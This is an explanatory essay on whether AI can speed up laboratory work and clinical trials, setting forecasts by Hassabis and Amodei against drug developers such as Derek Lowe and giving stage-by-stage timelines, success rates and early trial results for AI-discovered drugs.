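# Can AI shorten laboratory work and clinical trials? The dispute among biomedical scientists

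## How a drug is developed, and what each side claims

Drug development turns an idea about a disease into a medicine that doctors can prescribe. It starts in laboratories, goes through several rounds of tests on people, and ends with a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, deciding whether a company may sell the drug. The process usually takes more than ten years, and most drugs that reach human tests fail. In 2020 an AI system called AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins, and leaders of AI companies have since forecast that AI will greatly speed up medical progress. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has spoken of curing all disease within about a decade. Many drug developers think such forecasts misjudge which steps take the most time. One of the most widely read of these critics is Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who has worked in the industry since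 about 1989.

### One drug, from target to pharmacy

Suppose researchers want to develop a pill for osteoporosis, a disease in which bones thin and break. They begin by choosing a target, the molecule in the body (usually a protein) that the drug is meant to act on. Here it is an enzyme that certain cells use to dissolve old bone. The researchers hope that blocking the enzyme will slow bone loss and that denser bone will mean fewer fractures, but nobody yet knows whether either is true in people.

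Chemists then look for a compound that blocks the enzyme. They screen large collections of chemicals, find a few that work weakly, and make hundreds or thousands of variants. They test these for strength, for unwanted effects on other proteins, and for how long they last in the blood. Most of this is wet lab work, done on real chemicals, cells and animals rather than by computation. The best compound becomes the candidate, the one the company wants to test in people. The company must first give it to animals, usually a rodent and one other species, and look for harm. All the work up to this point is called preclinical.

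In Phase I, the company gives the pill to a few dozen volunteers, often healthy, at rising doses, mainly to learn what dose is safe. In Phase II, it gives the pill to a few hundred patients and looks for the first evidence of benefit. A group this small has too few fractures to show whether the pill prevents them, so the company measures bone density instead. In Phase III, it enrols thousands of patients, gives some the pill and the rest a placebo or an existing treatment, and counts the fractures in each group. If the pill group has clearly fewer fractures and tolerable side effects, the company sends its data to the regulator.

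The times and odds below are round figures for a typical drug, and single programmes stray from them by years.

| Stage | Typical time | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of target, design of a candidate | 3–5 years | outside the usual count |
| Safety studies in animals | about 1 year | outside the usual count |
| Phase I | 1–1.5 years | 55% |
| Phase II | 2–2.5 years | 35% |
| Phase III | 2–4 years | 70% |
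| Regulatory review | about 1 year | 90% |

The stages take ten to fifteen years in total. A candidate that enters human tests has about a 0.12 chance of approval (0.55 × 0.35 × 0.70 × 0.90), so a company has to start human tests on roughly eight candidates to get one approved drug. The odds fall most in Phase II, which is the first test in patients of the original hypothesis about the target.

Published success rates fall on either side of that 12 percent. Greka (2026), in *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, gives 13 percent from first human study to approval, a rate that has not changed in decades. Lowe, interviewed on The Chain (2025), a podcast about protein engineering and biotech, said that about 85 percent of drugs fail in clinical trials, which implies a success rate of about 15 percent. Hassabis puts the rate at about 10 percent. The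 figures differ partly because of rounding and partly because analysts count differently. A drug tested against three cancers may be counted once or three times. New versions of old medicines succeed more often than new molecules do, and cancer drugs fail more often than most, so the rate also depends on which drugs are included. Many recent candidates are still in trials, and analysts must either leave them out or guess their outcomes. Hassabis's figure is also ambiguous because he gives it for the whole process from target to market. If his count really starts at the target, 10 percent is high, since many projects fail before any human test.

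Estimates of cost vary more widely. Greka puts research and development at more than $1 billion for each approved drug, while Fortune (2026) puts it at more than $2 billion. Much of the difference between such estimates comes from whether they include the cost of failed drugs and whether they include a return on money tied up for a decade.

### What Hassabis and Amodei forecast

Hassabis is a computer scientist with a doctorate in neuroscience who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. He has a direct stake in the dispute because he also runs Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company that designs drugs with AI. The company announced in May 2026 that it had raised $2.1 billion (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

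He made his best-known forecast in an interview with the CBS programme 60 Minutes in April 2025. He said that AI might one day cure all disease and that this was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so", adding, "I don't see why not." Dattani and Trefethen, who present the medical podcast *Hard Drugs*, quote the passage in full. Business Today left out the "maybe" and the "or so" in its headline, *AI could eradicate all disease in just 10 years* (2025).

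In the same interview, Hassabis made a second claim, which gets less attention and is easier to test. According to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, he said that designing one drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might cut the years to months or even weeks. But ten years is roughly the time for the whole process from target to pharmacy, as Hassabis himself said in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), where he also said that human trials would still be necessary. Design takes perhaps three to five of those years. If chemists could finish it in a month, the osteoporosis pill would still be seven to ten years from the pharmacy.

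Some of his other statements make only the narrower claim. In Bloomberg's *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months* (September 2025), he said he hoped discovery would take months "in the next couple of years". In a conversation at Stanford, which McDowell (2026) introduced and published in June, he added an estimated cost of tens of millions of dollars, perhaps less, instead of billions.

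Hassabis has since dropped the date from his larger claim. At Google's developer conference in May 2026, he said the company hoped to rethink drug discovery "with the goal of one day solving all disease", words that Song ridicules in *‘Solve all diseases,’ you say?*. This does not amount to a retraction, because the 2025 remark also included "one day", and a funding press release from Isomorphic Labs quotes him on a "mission to solve all disease" with no deadline. But Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, quotes him hours after the keynote as wanting technology that cures "hundreds of diseases". That would be a triumph, but it would fall far short of "all". Greka counts more than eight thousand human genes in which mutations cause disease, and fewer than 5 percent of those have an available treatment.

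His own account of the steps also makes a ten-year deadline look hard to meet. In April 2026, on 20VC's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution* (2026), he said he expected the full design engine to be working in five to ten years. He thought "maybe a dozen or so" AI drugs would then have to get through the whole process to persuade regulators, as the news site Hvylya reported. In February he had hoped that Isomorphic's first cancer drugs would move towards trials by the end of 2026. In May Fortune (2026) reported that the company had none in trials and that he would not give a timeline. A candidate that entered Phase I at the end of 2026 and passed every test at the ordinary pace would reach patients between the end of 2032 and the end of 2035. So the decade he named in April 2025 is about long enough for the first few drugs to reach patients, and his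 plan relies on those drugs to persuade regulators to allow shortcuts for the rest.

In October 2024, Dario Amodei predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI would compress into 5 to 10 years the progress human biologists would otherwise have made in the next 50 to 100. Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells the kind of AI his forecast depends on, and he previously did research in proteomics, the large-scale measurement of proteins. He acknowledges that AI companies that talk up the benefits of AI "can come off like propagandists", and he calls his predictions guesswork.

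Amodei counts the 5 to 10 years from the arrival of what he calls powerful AI, not from October 2024. By his definition, powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone on tasks that last days or weeks, and can direct experiments and control laboratory equipment. It also runs as millions of copies, each thinking and acting at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could come as early as 2026, or much later. The 5 to 10 years had still not begun when he wrote a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which put powerful AI as little as one or two years away, or considerably further off.

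Hassabis's decade began when he spoke and ends around 2035. Amodei's five to ten years begin only when powerful AI arrives. If it arrives in 2027, his period ends between 2032 and 2037, and the two men seem to be predicting the same thing. If it arrives in 2035, his period ends between 2040 and 2045, so Hassabis could be proved wrong in 2035 while Amodei's prediction could still come true.

They also measure different things. An approved drug is the easiest to check: a regulator has judged that the benefits outweigh the harms for a particular group of patients. That need not be a cure, or anything like one. Amodei himself notes that the average cancer drug extends life by a few months. If the osteoporosis pill prevented a third of fractures, it would very likely win approval, and osteoporosis would still exist. "Cure" asks for far more, and "solve", the word Hassabis often prefers, has no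 settled meaning at all. (He does not always prefer it. On 20VC he said he wanted to "literally cure cancer".)

"Progress", Amodei's yardstick, is the hardest of the three to pin down, because the baseline is a hypothetical century of biology without powerful AI. He lists what that progress would include: nearly all infectious disease preventable or treatable, most cancer gone, Alzheimer's prevented, and the human lifespan doubled. For cancer he relies on the trend, a fall in death rates of about 2 percent a year. Compounded, that removes 64 percent of the death rate in 50 years and 87 percent in 100. The cut of 95 percent or more that he thinks possible would take almost 150 years at that rate, so at least this item goes beyond the compressed century he promises. The baseline may also be falling. Dattani and Trefethen bring up Eroom's law (Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards), which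 says that new drugs keep getting harder and more expensive to develop, while computer chips keep getting cheaper to make. If that continues, a hundred years of unaided progress would achieve less than the last hundred would suggest.

### Lowe and the drug makers

Lowe was a medicinal chemist at Schering-Plough, Bayer and Vertex before he moved to Novartis, where he is a director in the Chemical Biology Therapeutics group. Outside work he writes *In the Pipeline*, a blog on the drug industry that the journal *Science* publishes. Novartis is one of Isomorphic's partners, though Lowe says he speaks only for himself. His profession is also among those that AI might change most.

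In July 2025, New Scientist quoted Derek Lowe as saying that statements like Hassabis's forecast made him want to stare silently out of the window, mumbling. The remark expresses exasperation without giving an argument, and it makes him sound more hostile to AI than he is. Two months later, on The Chain, he complained of slowly becoming the "designated AI skeptic" on conference panels. "I'm not a skeptic, I like the stuff," he tells the organisers; he only sounds gloomy next to the wildest hype. He warned chemists against assuming that AI will do everything perfectly next week or writing it off as garbage. In BioCentury's *How Derek Lowe made a blog about drug development popular* (2024), he called himself "a short-term pessimist and a long-term optimist".

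He is pessimistic about the short term mostly because of biology. He argues that drugs fail largely because nobody understands disease well enough to know which target to pursue, and he expects AI to help least with the problems that cost the industry most. He is also scathing about chatbots, which in September 2025 he thought were getting better mainly at producing convincing nonsense. Language models have improved a great deal in the year since, so that criticism is already dated. His argument about biology does not depend on it, because even a model that is much better at reading the literature cannot find a fact about the human body that nobody has measured.

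Dattani and Trefethen describe the wider disagreement as one between two worldviews whose holders seldom talk to each other. People in the first camp, common in San Francisco, believe that the physical world is knowable and that science is short of brilliant minds. They expect hundreds of millions of artificial minds to work out the smallest set of experiments needed to learn how to keep people healthy. The second view is more common among practising scientists and people who have developed drugs. They think the body is hard even to measure without harming the person, and that delays come mostly after discovery, from side effects, the expense of trials, manufacturing, and getting the drug to those who need it.

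Neither Hassabis nor Amodei fully fits the first camp. Hassabis expects trials to continue and regulators to want proof. Amodei writes that cells and animals run at a fixed speed, and that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". Lowe, for his part, expects machines to take over more and more of the routine work in chemistry, and welcomes it. Both sides accept that AI is useful to people who make drugs, but they disagree about which rows of the table it can change, and by how much.

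The dispute involves three questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others. Can AI speed up laboratory work, and so shorten the years before the first human test? Can it choose drugs that work in patients, so that more than one candidate in eight succeeds? Would better drugs shorten the trials themselves?

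## Whether AI can speed up laboratory work

In the years before a treatment is first tested in humans, researchers spend part of their time thinking and the rest waiting for cells to grow, reactions to finish, and animals to fall ill or stay well. AI can already do part of the thinking, so the disagreement is mostly about how long the work would still take if the thinking took almost no time.

### Amodei's case for a tenfold speed-up

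Amodei starts from the economic concept of marginal returns, which is how much one more unit of something adds when everything else stays the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He asks what biology would gain from far more intelligence if its other resources stayed the same.

He thinks many biologists underrate the gain because they picture AI as a tool for analysing existing data. He imagines a "virtual biologist" that decides which experiments to run, carries them out through robots or human staff, and invents new methods. He argues that more than half of all progress in biology comes from major discoveries made roughly once a year. Most of these are tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, genome sequencing and new kinds of microscope. He believes such discoveries depend on talent and could come at least ten times as often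 with many more gifted researchers. Since most do not depend on one another, AI could pursue many in parallel. At ten times the current rate, 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10 years.

The "more than half" is a rough guess, and the forecast is sensitive to it. If major discoveries account for exactly half of progress and come ten times faster, while the other half continues at its old pace, overall progress runs at 5.5 times the old rate (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1). Ten years then bring 55 years' worth of progress, which barely reaches the bottom of Amodei's range. A higher figure depends on his further claim that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows" from the big discoveries.

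He notes that the same few people often make several of these discoveries and that many successful projects had little money, which he takes as evidence that talent is what is scarce. The first point is weak evidence, because a scientist who succeeds once also gets a better laboratory and first choice of students. He also argues that many discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes.

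The history of CRISPR supports him only in part, because some of those 25 years went on experiments that nobody could have skipped. Japanese researchers reported the repetitive DNA in 1987 without knowing what it did. In 2005 three groups compared it with DNA databases and noticed that parts of it matched viruses, a connection that an AI searching the databases might have made sooner. But it took laboratory work, published in 2007, to show that the system protects bacteria from viruses, and more laboratory work to find out how its enzymes cut DNA.

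Niko McCarty, a founding editor of the biology essay publisher Asimov Press, replied to Amodei in November 2024 with *Levers for Biological Progress*. McCarty shares Amodei's hopes but thinks many of the bottlenecks are physical. Putting a new piece of DNA into cells, a step in nearly every experiment in molecular biology, takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. A made-to-order human gene costs several hundred dollars, and the price of synthetic DNA has not fallen since 2020.

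These requirements matter most for Amodei's premise about parallel work. A million virtual biologists could think up a million experiments at once, but they would have to wait for the DNA, cells, and robot or human hands that each experiment needs. More money could pay for more laboratories, but the cells in each experiment would still take just as long to divide.

Robots also miss things. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse. Rodriques's laboratory took six months to find out that one project kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with an enzyme. He expects people to stay closely involved until a robot can pick up a dish and notice an oily film that should not be there.

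McCarty also does not expect simulation to replace experiments soon. Biologists cannot reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in *E. coli*, the bacterium they know best. When scientists deleted a gene called *Akt1* in mice, about 40 percent of the mice died as newborns and the rest seemed normal. Building a "virtual cell" that could forecast such results would first require far better measurements of real cells.

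Amodei concedes much of this. He accepts that cells and animals set a fixed pace, that biological data is often too noisy to isolate one cause, that the body's chemistry is hard to untangle, and that laws and institutions slow things down. These limits are why he predicts a tenfold speed-up rather than a hundredfold one, since some experiments have to follow others and some will fail the first time. Over the longer run, he expects AI to find ways around the limits, such as cell tests that replace animal tests. McCarty says the bottlenecks do not "need" AI, but that people would probably solve them faster with it.

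Biomedical scientists still differ on the size of the gain. McCarty suggests that faster-growing bacteria, or cloning without living cells, could save a day or two per experiment. Cutting two days from a week-long experiment makes it 1.4 times as fast. A tenfold gain would have to come mainly from choosing better experiments, so that fewer have to be run in sequence.

### What Isomorphic's engine can replace

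Isomorphic's drug design engine, IsoDDE, is meant to speed up the rounds of making and testing variants that lead to a drug candidate. To see how a compound fits its target, chemists may also have to grow crystals of the protein with the compound attached and examine them with X-rays. The engine, described in Isomorphic Labs' *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026), predicts the fit and the strength of binding on a computer. It also predicts where on a protein a drug could attach and how antibodies bind to their targets.

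The company's results below come from a trade-press summary, *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*. AlphaFold 3 is the 2024 version of AlphaFold, and Boltz-2 is an open-source rival.

| Prediction | Measure | IsoDDE | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit of compound and protein | Success on the structures least like the training data | 50% | AlphaFold 3: 23.3% |
| Fit of antibody and target | Highly accurate predictions, out of 334 new pairs | 39% | AlphaFold 3: 17%; Boltz-2: 2% |
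| Strength of binding, first test set | Correlation with laboratory values (1 is perfect) | 0.85 | Physics simulation: 0.78 |
| Strength of binding, second test set | Same | 0.73 | Physics simulation: 0.72 |
| Binding sites | Precision and recall combined (1 is perfect) | 0.75 | P2Rank, an open-source program: 0.51 |
| Hidden binding sites | Same | 0.17 | P2Rank: 0.10 |

The first row matters most because a new target is often unlike anything in the training data, but half of the predictions in that row failed. The engine predicts binding strength only slightly more accurately than the physics simulations do, and on the second test set the two are almost equally accurate. Its larger advantage is that it does not need a crystal structure to start from and, according to Isomorphic Labs, takes a fraction of the time and cost of the simulations.

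A chemist who uses the engine can skip some crystal work and much of the screening, and make only the compounds that rank well. Researchers still have to make those compounds and test them in cells and animals.

Max Jaderberg, Isomorphic's president, wrote that an AI agent searches for suitable molecules in two to four days, according to an enthusiastic article in the Chinese technology press, 新智元's *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！AI用几天打穿10的60次方化学宇宙，制药业迎“iPhone时刻”* (2026). The article compares this with reference molecules that took human experts three to five years. But those years presumably include making and testing compounds, whereas the agent's search is done on a computer. Isomorphic did test the agent's molecules in the laboratory, and the article calls the results excellent but does not give the share that failed.

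Outside scientists take the engine seriously. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, called it a major advance but said that "we know nothing of the details". Isomorphic keeps the model and its methods private. Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals wondered how much of the gain came from drug companies' private data. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubted that such data was essential and expected others to catch up.

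No drug designed with Isomorphic Labs' engine has entered a human trial. Hassabis first promised trials by the end of 2025, then in January 2026 moved the date to the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). On 17 November Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding and "positive preclinical results", but trials had not yet begun. The round brought its total funding to $7.7 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026).

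Hassabis again declined to give a date for the trials. According to *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks* (Dina, 2026), he said the company had more than 20 programmes, its submissions to regulators were on track, and it would have more to announce in 2027. Two days after the funding, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a research collaboration with the drug company MSD, which is not a trial. The company looks likely to miss a second deadline.

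The delay is weak evidence against the engine. Hassabis founded Isomorphic in 2021, and five years is about the usual time from choosing a target to a first human test. The company also had to build the engine in those years. The next few programmes will be a fairer test of its speed, since they can use it from the start.

### Experiments that AI has designed

OpenAI tested its GPT-5 model on the DNA work that McCarty complains about. *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research* (December 2025) describes how GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard cloning procedure, scientists carried them out, and the model used the results to propose more. The final procedure produced 79 times as many correct clones from the same amount of DNA. The higher yield helps when DNA is scarce, but the bacteria still needed their usual time to grow.

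A second experiment came closer to a virtual biologist. GPT-5 designed experiments for an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to make a protein more cheaply without living cells. OpenAI reported in *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (February 2026) that the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds and cut the cost by 40 percent. The experiment fits Amodei's picture well because thousands of tests ran side by side, but each round had to wait for the previous one. Results in both experiments were also quick and easy to measure, unlike those in much of biology.

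By November 2026 OpenAI's general-purpose models could design new proteins. The company's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports laboratory evidence that designs based on GPT-6.2's work bound to five different targets. About 11 percent of the designs bound, according to UA.News in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026). At that rate, a laboratory that makes 50 designs can expect five or six to bind, and the work would take a week or two. Specialised biology models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates, so the figure does not measure what GPT-6.2 could do alone. Binding is also an early step, because a protein can bind tightly to its target and still do nothing useful in the body.

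Anthropic's best-known result came from a search done without a laboratory. In September 2026 the company said that about 950 copies of its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours each, some 20,000 hours in total, and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that in early October nobody yet knew what the system did.

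Credit for the find is also in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, but did not allege deliberate copying. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them. The find is at roughly the stage CRISPR was at in 1987, a curious stretch of DNA with no known purpose.

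### Lowe on data and new knowledge

Lowe's first doubt is about the data that models learn from. To make a particular molecule, a chemist has to work out which reactions would build it, and in principle a model could learn this from the published chemistry literature. On The Chain, Lowe called that literature a "steaming, disorganized pile". It pained him to say so, but he thought chemists might have to rerun many old reactions under controlled conditions to get data clean enough to learn from.

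There is hardly any data on some newer kinds of drug. Lowe is excited by one such kind, molecules with one end that grips a harmful protein and another that brings in the cell's machinery to destroy it. Small changes to the link between the ends can have large effects that chemists find extremely hard to predict. He expects machine learning to help eventually, once there is enough solid data.

This objection is more about delay and great expense than a permanent barrier. Rerunning thousands of reactions under fixed conditions is the kind of repetitive work that Lowe wants machines to do, and the Ginkgo experiment suggests that an automated laboratory can handle that many. Chemistry with hot solvents and awkward solids is harder to automate than mixing liquids on a plate, so automating it may take years.

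Lowe's other objection would be permanent if it held. He proposes a "conservation of knowledge", like the conservation of energy, under which rearranging existing text can draw attention to things somebody already knew but cannot create knowledge. Mathematics in 2026 is a clear counterexample, because AI produced results that nobody knew before and that required no experiments. In October OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that multiplies very long numbers in slightly fewer steps than most experts had believed possible, as David Harvey explained in a note (October 2026). In November the company settled, with a computer-checked proof, how few operations a standard type of circuit needs to compute the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, as Andreas Maier described in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (December 2026).

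But a theorem follows from its axioms, so everything a proof needs is already available, and a computer can check each step. No one can deduce from published work whether a new compound damages the liver. So Lowe is wrong about text in general but right about many of the facts that drug makers most need. Published data can also support conclusions that nobody has yet drawn, as it did with the match between CRISPR and viruses. Finding such a conclusion is valuable, though Lowe would call it drawing attention to something and Amodei would call it a discovery.

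The objection applies only to a model that only reads. A model that also orders experiments gets new facts from them, as Lowe does, but the cells take just as long.

### How much time faster laboratory work would save

At the midpoints of the time ranges given earlier, a drug takes 5 years to reach its first human test and another 7.5 years to reach approval, or 12.5 years in all. Faster laboratory work shortens only the 5 years before human testing.

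| Early work | Years before human tests | Years in trials and review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At today's speed | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Design ten times faster, animal studies unchanged | 1.4 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| All of it ten times faster | 0.5 | 7.5 | 8 |
| Instant | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

A tenfold speed-up would save four and a half of the five years of early work, and making that work instant would save only six months more. Fiona Marshall, who heads biomedical research at Novartis, thinks AI could eventually take five years off discovery, according to Fortune. Her estimate is about as optimistic as the table allows. She also said that AI could not bypass safety trials in people.

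The second row is more realistic for a design engine, because a better molecule doesn't shorten a safety study that requires dosing animals for six months.

Faster design could also produce more candidates. Dina quotes Hassabis telling Bloomberg that Isomorphic was building a platform for "hundreds of drugs a year". If 200 candidates a year entered human tests and succeeded at today's rate of about 12 percent, roughly 24 would win approval, some seven and a half years later. The other 176 would fail, most after companies had paid for trials and patients had volunteered.

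## Whether AI can choose drugs that work in patients

To reduce failures in trials, AI would have to help drug developers decide what to test in people, which is the decision they most often get wrong.

### Lowe's ranking of problems

On The Chain, Lowe ranked the problems a medicinal chemist faces. The most immediate is which molecule to make next and how to make it. A harder one is how strongly the compound must act on its target and how completely it must spare other proteins. Harder still is whether the target is the right one for the disease. The last is whether the company should work on that disease at all. He gave the example of Alzheimer's, where trials are slow and very expensive and nobody knows the cause, so the money might do more good elsewhere. He thinks AI will not help with these larger questions.

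For the osteoporosis pill, AI might find a compound that blocks the bone-dissolving enzyme more strongly without blocking similar enzymes. But even a compound that does this perfectly will fail if blocking the enzyme does not prevent fractures.

Century of Bio's *Machine brains and their discontents* quotes Lowe as writing that no existing AI system reduced the risk of failure from a wrong target or from toxicity. He was commenting on BenevolentAI, a company that had used AI to propose a target for eczema. In 2023 its drug proved safe in a 28-day trial of 91 adults but failed to relieve itching or inflammation. The trial directly tested a target that AI had helped to choose, though one failure is weak evidence because most new targets fail.

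He also said that the target is wrong more than 80 percent of the time, which is an overestimate. Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence* collects several studies of why drugs fail. In one, 57 percent of failures were for lack of efficacy, 17 percent for safety, and 22 percent for commercial or funding reasons. In another, lack of efficacy accounted for 51 percent of failures in Phase II and 66 percent in Phase III. Some of those drugs may have had the right target but reached the tissue in too small a dose or been given to the wrong patients. Still, lack of efficacy stops far more drugs than toxicity does, which fits Lowe's view that biology is the larger problem.

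Drug companies can get better at choosing drugs that work in patients. AstraZeneca reviewed its projects from 2005 to 2010 and found recurring weaknesses in the evidence for targets, in drug exposure and in the choice of patients. It then demanded stronger evidence on each, and the share of its candidates that got through Phase III rose from 4 to 19 percent. People achieved this with better data and more discipline, so it is at least possible that AI could help them improve further.

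### Predictive validity

Before the first human test, researchers rely on models of the disease, such as a computer simulation, a dish of cells or a mouse. Predictive validity is how well results in these models forecast results in patients. Jack Scannell, the analyst who coined the term Eroom's law, has argued that predictive validity affects the productivity of drug research more than anything else. Decoding Bio's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* describes his finding that slightly better models can matter more than a much larger search for drugs.

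A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose compounds' scores in the model and their true benefits in patients both follow a bell curve, and the company picks the compound with the highest score. Measured in standard deviations above the average, the expected benefit of its pick is the expected top score multiplied by the correlation between scores and benefits. The expected top score is about 2.5 among 100 compounds and about 3.9 among 10,000.

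| Compounds tested | Correlation with benefit in patients | Expected benefit of the pick, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

Raising the correlation between laboratory results and results in patients from 0.3 to 0.5 helps more than testing a hundred times as many compounds. AI makes it much cheaper to search through more compounds, but it raises the correlation only if it learns from data that are informative about patients. An AI trained on a misleading mouse model will learn to predict results in mice, not in patients. Scannell similarly argues that AI relying on poor biological models produces wrong answers faster.

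### Where fewer failures would save most

In August 2026 Andreas Bender and colleagues, including Scannell and Shaywitz, published a Perspective in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* on where AI could save the most. They modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success rate at each stage, and found that greater clinical success, especially around Phase II, had the largest effect (Shaywitz, 2026, *AI in Drug R&D*).

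Bender and Isidro Cortés-Ciriano had made a similar calculation in 2021. They assumed that AI would cut either the failure rate or the cost of each stage by 20 percent, whichever saved more. Cheaper experiments saved more in the earliest stages, while fewer failures saved more at most later stages. In *AI in drug discovery*, an essay for the OECD, Szalay puts the total saving at slightly over $1 billion per new drug.

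A 20 percent cut in failures gets the most additional drugs through when it comes in the phase where failures are most common. Suppose the pass rates are 50 percent in Phase I, 40 percent in Phase II and 55 percent in Phase III, leaving out regulatory review. These differ a little from the rates given earlier, but the first two are the usual benchmarks for AI drugs. Cutting Phase II failures by a fifth, from 60 to 48 percent, raises the pass rate from 40 to 52 percent, so 30 percent more drugs get through. The same cut in Phase I lets through 20 percent more.

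The next table uses the same starting rates to compare two larger improvements, each of which multiplies one pass rate by 1.7.

| Pass rates in Phases I, II and III | Candidates needed for one approval | Entering Phase II | Entering Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 40%, 55% | 9.1 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 85%, 40%, 55% | 5.3 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 50%, 68%, 55% | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

Either improvement alone raises the overall success rate from 11 to 18.7 percent, so the company needs nearly four fewer early programmes for each approval. With the better Phase I, it still has to run 4.5 Phase II trials per approval, while the better Phase II reduces that number by almost two.

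Most AI work nevertheless goes into finding molecules that bind to a target, where researchers have far more data and can check a prediction in days. Shaywitz notes that public databases list more than a million compounds with known biological activity, while only a few thousand drugs are on the market. Data on whether drugs help patients are also harder to learn from. Szalay points out that a cancer patient who comes back after treatment may have a changed tumour, so for training purposes they are a different patient.

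Daphne Koller, an AI researcher who founded the drug company insitro, divides the work into three tasks: finding what drives a disease, making a drug that acts on it, and matching the drug to patients. She thinks AI has become good at the second task but is making drugs for the wrong targets. About a quarter of the drug-target pairings in the industry's 2024 pipeline involved 37 targets. Her company's business depends on the first task being the important one, but the failure statistics support her view.

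### What the clinical record shows

Regulators do not define "AI-discovered". The term can cover anything from drugs for which AI proposed both the target and the molecule to compounds that chemists improved with some machine learning against a known target. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites one count of more than 173 AI-designed programmes in clinical development and another of 117 "AI-enabled" drugs. Patents do not show which drugs AI discovered either, because US law allows only people to be inventors.

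The best-known early analysis, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024), found that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase I, against a historical norm of about half, and that about 40 percent passed Phase II. ProMarket calls the Phase II rate ordinary for the industry. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the investment data firm PitchBook compared it with an industry average of 29 percent, which would make it a clear improvement. But the analysis covered only about two dozen molecules, and fewer had finished Phase II, so it could not show which comparison was right.

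Newer figures support the same conclusion. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies had a Phase I success rate of 75 percent over the latest three years, well above the rate for other programmes at similar companies. In Phase II they did about as well as the others, and too few had finished Phase III to compare. This is better evidence than a comparison with the whole industry because the companies were of similar size, but the group was still small.

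A Phase I success rate of 75 percent would be valuable even if the other rates in the example above stayed the same, because it would raise overall success from 11 to 16.5 percent. Most of the programmes in IQVIA's group used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target, and a smaller share used it to find the target. They are therefore a better test of whether AI can design molecules than of whether it can find targets.

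In *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues counted 117 clinical-stage AI-enabled drugs for the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. According to IntuitionLabs, 60 of those drugs had completed Phase I by December 2025, and 8 had completed Phase II. A drug can complete a trial and still fail it. Even if five of the eight had passed Phase II, that would prove little, because eight drugs with an ordinary 40 percent success rate would do at least that well about one time in six.

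### Rentosertib, REC-994 and zasocitinib

Rentosertib is the clearest case of a drug whose target and molecule both came from AI. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and is often fatal. The company used AI to identify TNIK, an enzyme involved in scarring, and then to generate molecules that would block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took roughly 18 months to get from target discovery to a preclinical candidate.

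*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a Phase IIa trial, a small early form of Phase II, in which 71 patients in China received one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gain was 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres, so the true gain could be large or close to zero.

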